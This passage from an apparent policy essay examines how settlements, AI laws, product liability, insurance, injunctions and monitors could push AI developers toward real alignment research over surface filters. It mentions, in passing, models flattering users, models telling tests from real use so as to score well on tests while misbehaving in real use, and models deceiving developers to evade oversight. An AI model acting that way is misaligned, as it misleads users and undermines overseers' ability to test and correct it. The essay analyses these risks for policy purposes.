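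Critics answer that the product stays much the same. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, compared the time limit to allowing a child two hours of cigarettes a day (Ortutay, 2026, *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*). Josh Golin, who runs the child-safety group Fairplay, wanted Meta to turn off its recommendation algorithms for teenagers by default, but a teenager or parent has to opt out of them. Rossini says the agreement curbs infinite scrolling, but Meta's list of terms includes only a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use.

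The critics have the better argument here. Meta's recommendation system is its closest equivalent to a model's disposition, and Meta can obey nearly every term of its settlement without finding out why that system keeps teenagers scrolling. If the states settled with OpenAI on similar terms, teenagers might be limited to two hours a day with a chatbot that flattered them as much as before.

The age checks are more promising. Within a year, Meta must distinguish under-13s, teenagers and adults to a set level of accuracy, and outsiders will test the results. Béjar praised this requirement because it measures effectiveness rather than effort. Meta has to find a method that works, and asking for a date of birth presumably won't be enough.

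A settlement with an AI developer could similarly set a maximum rate at which its model encourages delusions or emotional dependence. Filters are bad at detecting such vague harms, so the developer would probably have to change the model itself. But it could also train the model to do well on the tests that measure this rate, and some models already distinguish tests from real use. The testers would therefore need samples of real conversations as well as tests the developer had never seen.

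Auditors would also need some power over the developer. Meta's auditor can examine its data, systems and staff, and Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The public will see summaries but probably not the full reports, and the audits stop after five years.

The settlement's most original feature is that it would cost Meta another $5.3 billion if TikTok and YouTube accepted the same restrictions. Meta has urged them to accept anyway.

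A similar clause could help with alignment research, which developers underfund partly because rivals can use the results for free. In the earlier numerical example, a $25 million research programme became worth funding once four similar developers shared the cost. States could require every developer that settles to pay into the same programme. Meta's agreement already sets up an independent research foundation and requires Meta to share consenting users' data with it.

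### Fines for failing to follow a process

Three laws now penalise developers of very capable models for neglecting safety procedures, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

| Law | What triggers a penalty | Maximum | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, or refusing the European Commission information or access to a model | €15m or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
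| California's SB 53 | Failing to publish a safety framework, breaking it, making false statements about catastrophic risk, or not reporting a critical incident | $1m per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar failures | $1m, then $3m for later violations | Due in January 2027 |

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents. California's law applies its penalties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades oversight inside the company. They must also report certain incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. This reporting rule concerns how the model tends to behave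 rather than whether it produces a particular prohibited output.

These laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model with such strong hacking skills, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the framework's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were only meant for models that could also act independently for long periods.

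A common objection is that rules like these produce paperwork. The legal scholar Ari Waldman has made this objection to privacy law, arguing that policies, audits and training courses can become symbols of compliance that replace actual privacy protection. The evidence on German privacy policies fits his argument, since the GDPR made them more complete but no easier to read.

The objection is particularly strong against SB 53, because the company writes the framework it must follow. It can no longer promise nothing, but it can promise little and word it loosely. The $1 million penalty is also tiny for a company like Meta, which on average made that much profit in less than nine minutes in 2025. The European maximum is much more serious, since a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, many times the cost of the $25 million research programme.

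Even so, the cheapest way to avoid a fine under any of these laws is to complete the required steps, so the laws would reward alignment work only if those steps included it. A regulator could require a developer to explain why each serious incident happened, check whether the same cause produces other failures, and redo the analysis if the explanation is poor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for the AI Act, which includes root-cause analysis of serious incidents. Whether developers respond with research or a few paragraphs of speculation depends on who reads the analysis. As with German privacy policies, the regulator's budget may matter as much as the size of the fine.

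Paperwork still has some value. If the rules required developers to report their staff and computing power, it could provide figures that nobody now has on how much each developer spends on alignment.

### Strict liability for software in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries caused by defective products, including software. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, treat AI developers as manufacturers even if people use their software only through the internet (European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024)). American courts have not settled this point. More than 70 American organisations support a model bill that would settle it in the same way, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave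 of State Regulation*.

Several of the directive's rules make shallow responses less useful. Warnings can't make a defective product safe, so the kind of disclaimer that helped OpenAI in Georgia should count for less. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. When a case is too technical for the victim to prove a defect, the court must presume one if the victim shows that it is likely. Victims don't have to explain how the AI system works.

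The directive also protects manufacturers that improve their products, because releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. American companies have to worry more that a redesign will help the plaintiff. But a European court can order a manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. That evidence could include internal research into a model's failures.

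The directive has large gaps. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover damage to reputation, so it wouldn't have helped the publishers in Munich. It also excludes information from its definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer may argue that a chatbot's bad advice is information too.

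The part of product liability law that matters most for research is the development risks defence. Izquierdo Grau, Hofmann and Pflücke (2025), in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, call it one of the pillars of product liability law. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the manufacturer knew.

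A developer therefore gains nothing by ignoring published research. It also has to keep up with new findings, because the defence takes account of what became known while the product was still under the manufacturer's control. A developer that can update a model still controls it. If researchers in 2028 published a way to detect hidden deception, a developer could no longer plead ignorance about a model it had released in 2027 and still updated.

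The defence also doesn't cover a defect that could have been discovered, even if nobody could have fixed it. Chatbots are known to sometimes flatter people and invent facts, so a developer whose model injures someone in one of these ways should have to pay even if no fix exists. This gives the developer a reason to look for one.

The defence that nobody could have found a defect can discourage research into unfamiliar failures. Suppose a developer expects 100 injuries, each costing it €1 million if it is held liable, and thinks this defence has a 40% chance of succeeding. Its expected penalty is €60 million. A €10 million research programme has a 30% chance of finding the defect. If it did, the developer could prevent 60 of the injuries but would lose its defence for the other 40. The research would therefore raise the developer's total expected cost from €60 million to €64 million.

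| | Expected penalty without research | Expected penalty with research | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence available | €60m | €54m | €6m |
| No defence | €100m | €82m | €18m |

The developer would pay for the research only if the defence did not exist, assuming that victims would learn of the discovery. Publishing the discovery would also weaken every other developer's defence, so they have little reason to welcome it.

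A country could remove the defence for AI systems. Finland and Luxembourg removed it under the previous directive, and the new one lets countries keep such rules or introduce them for particular types of product if they can justify this in the public interest. The main argument against removing the defence is that companies would release fewer new products if they had to pay damages for dangers that nobody could foresee. Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research institute, took this view in a 2004 study for the European Commission, and the retreat of American vaccine makers gives it some support. But those companies earned little from vaccines compared with what they stood to lose. For a large AI developer, I think removing the defence would probably do more to encourage research than to keep products off the market.

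With or without the defence, however, the directive doesn't make filters any less attractive.

### Insurance

An insurer that has to pay for a developer's accidents has a reason to prevent them. But a developer that has insurance also has less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when the first effect is larger than the second. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer.)

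Trout first looks for reasons why a company would take too little care without insurance, such as an inability to pay for the harm it might cause, overconfidence or a race for customers. If there are no such reasons, insurance can do little good. Trout then asks whether the insurer has the means and motive to correct these problems, for instance by inspecting companies, charging careful ones less, refusing to cover risky practices or funding safety research.

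On this analysis, insurance should work best for catastrophes that harm bystanders. It should help much less with small accidents and injuries to a company's own customers, because the market already gives the company some reason to prevent those. Most lawsuits against chatbot developers concern customers, so insuring against them might spread the cost without making the models much safer.

The case for insurance is stronger for research, because an insurer that covered every developer would save on claims whichever of them benefited from a discovery. In the earlier example, none of the ten developers would pay for the $25 million research programme alone. A single insurer for all ten would pay for it, because the programme would save it $72 million in claims.

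Ordinary insurers are unlikely to play this role. Trout and colleagues report that most cover for AI agents is now "silent", meaning that it comes from general policies in which insurers neither priced the risk nor excluded it. Insurers have begun to add exclusions. The report recommends that, at least for now, they exclude losses caused by failures at the company that supplied the underlying model, because three suppliers account for more than 80% of deployments and one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. This exclusion is sensible for insurers, but it means that they would press a hospital or a bank to put better safeguards around a model, while nobody would press the developer to improve the model.

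Trout therefore wants governments to require the largest developers to buy insurance that covers only catastrophes. The best insurer would be a specialist with no competitors, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. A developer couldn't meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. The members of a mutual would have good reason to check each other's work, since each would help pay for the others' disasters.

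Insurers have improved safety in other fields. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the dangers of electricity. Later, a project pooled data on medical malpractice claims and produced guidance that contributed to a sharp fall in deaths.

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical about regulation by insurance. According to Trout's summary of the sceptics' evidence, insurers have often failed to make their customers more careful and have set prices too low to win business. They have even encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information, for example by having lawyers control data-breach investigations. Like a regulator, an insurer can reward a developer only for safety that it can measure. With new models appearing every few months, it would learn little from past claims and would have to rely on imperfect tests.

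The insurance industry may also be too small. According to the complaint by Platkin LLP, Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock-market listing that all the world's insurers together might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A mutual could still fund research, but its members wouldn't have enough money at stake to match the harm.

### Orders to stop and outside monitors

A court can also order a company to do something or to stop doing it. Four advocacy groups sued five large AI developers in November 2026, asking a California court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026). The groups rely on a state law against unfair competition. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices they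 call unlawful include building self-improving AI and superintelligence.

An unconditional ban prevents harm from new models but gives nobody a reason to fund research, because the cheapest way to obey it is to stop the banned activity. A ban that ended when the developer proved its model was under control would give the developer such a reason. Suppose this ban blocks the release of a model that would earn $1 billion a year. A $25 million research programme with a 30% chance of ending the ban a year early would be worth $300 million to the developer, twelve times its cost. No fine described so far gives a developer so strong a reason to do research.

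The effect of such a ban would depend on what the court accepted as proof. Italy lifted its 2023 order against ChatGPT after OpenAI added the notices and age check that the regulator had asked for. If a court accepted a good filter as proof, the developer would supply one. If it required proof that a model has the right aims, the ban might never end, since the plaintiffs themselves say there is no reliable way to control these systems.

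President Trump argues that the United States must develop AI rapidly to stay ahead of China. That argument also counts against the order, which would bind five American companies and none of their Chinese rivals. A court might prefer to leave such a decision to Congress.

A less drastic option is to put an independent monitor inside the company. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has proposed such monitors as one punishment for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. His proposal would also let the state suspend a company's business in Florida, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Legislators can't consider it before March unless someone calls a special session.

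Under this proposal, outputs trigger liability, so a developer would probably add filters or withdraw from Florida. Uthmeier has not said how much a company would have to know or intend before it became liable, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), so it is hard for a developer to know which precautions would protect it. OpenAI already argues in the lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting that it isn't liable for someone else's crime.

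The monitor is the more useful idea because it could see how hard a developer's researchers are looking for the causes of bad behaviour, while courts usually judge the developer's care from the outside and after an accident. A company can't satisfy that kind of check with a filter. In OpenAI's case, a monitor could have compared the computing power the superalignment team asked for with what it received.

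Monitors can miss things too, as Facebook's privacy auditor did in the Cambridge Analytica case. Rossini asks who will choose the auditor under Meta's new settlement, what the auditor will be able to see, and what will happen if Meta obeys the letter of the agreement but redesigns its apps to get around it. The settlement requires Meta and a committee of state attorneys general to agree on the auditor, so Meta can veto any candidate.

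### Smaller penalties for research or prompt reporting

Governments can also reward deeper work by reducing penalties for companies that do it. The simplest way is to give a company time to fix a problem before anyone sues. The Florida House of Representatives' *HB 659* (2026), a bill on companion chatbots, would require the state to give an operator 30 days to correct a suspected violation. An operator could add a filter in that time, but could not find out why a model encourages self-harm. Short deadlines therefore reward shallow fixes, although they also protect users.

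Under a US Department of Justice policy, a company that reports its own crime, cooperates and corrects the problem can often avoid prosecution, and correcting the problem includes analyzing its root causes. The AI Act gives developers a weaker form of credit. When the European Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the developer has made under the code of practice.

A credit would have to be large to change the developer's decision in the earlier example. With its filter in place, the developer expects to pay $40 million a year in penalties, and the $25 million research programme would save it only $7.2 million. If running the programme also earned a 55% credit against the remaining penalties, the total saving would be about $25.2 million, just enough to justify the programme. The credit would cost whoever collects the penalties about $18 million, roughly as much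 as the research grant discussed earlier.

The grant is probably the better choice. A discount on penalties is worth most to developers with the most incidents and nothing to a developer that expects no penalties, even if they all do the same research. The discount also encourages companies to describe ordinary safety training as alignment research. A regulator could limit this by giving credit only for an explanation of a failure that independent researchers can reproduce. OpenAI's account of how users' ratings made GPT-4o flatter people might have qualified if OpenAI had given outsiders enough information to test it.

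Prompt reporting is easier to verify than research. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives much of the fine for a company that finds its own violation, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it quickly. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that companies using this policy mostly disclosed minor violations, such as faulty records. AI developers might likewise report many trivial failures but not the serious ones.

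In the earlier example of a hidden incident, the developer would publish only if it thought the chance of exposure was above 20%. California's $1 million fine for not reporting would lower that threshold to 19.8%. Halving the $20 million cost of publishing would lower the threshold to 10%. But that money would go to the victims, and a government can easily discount only its own fines.
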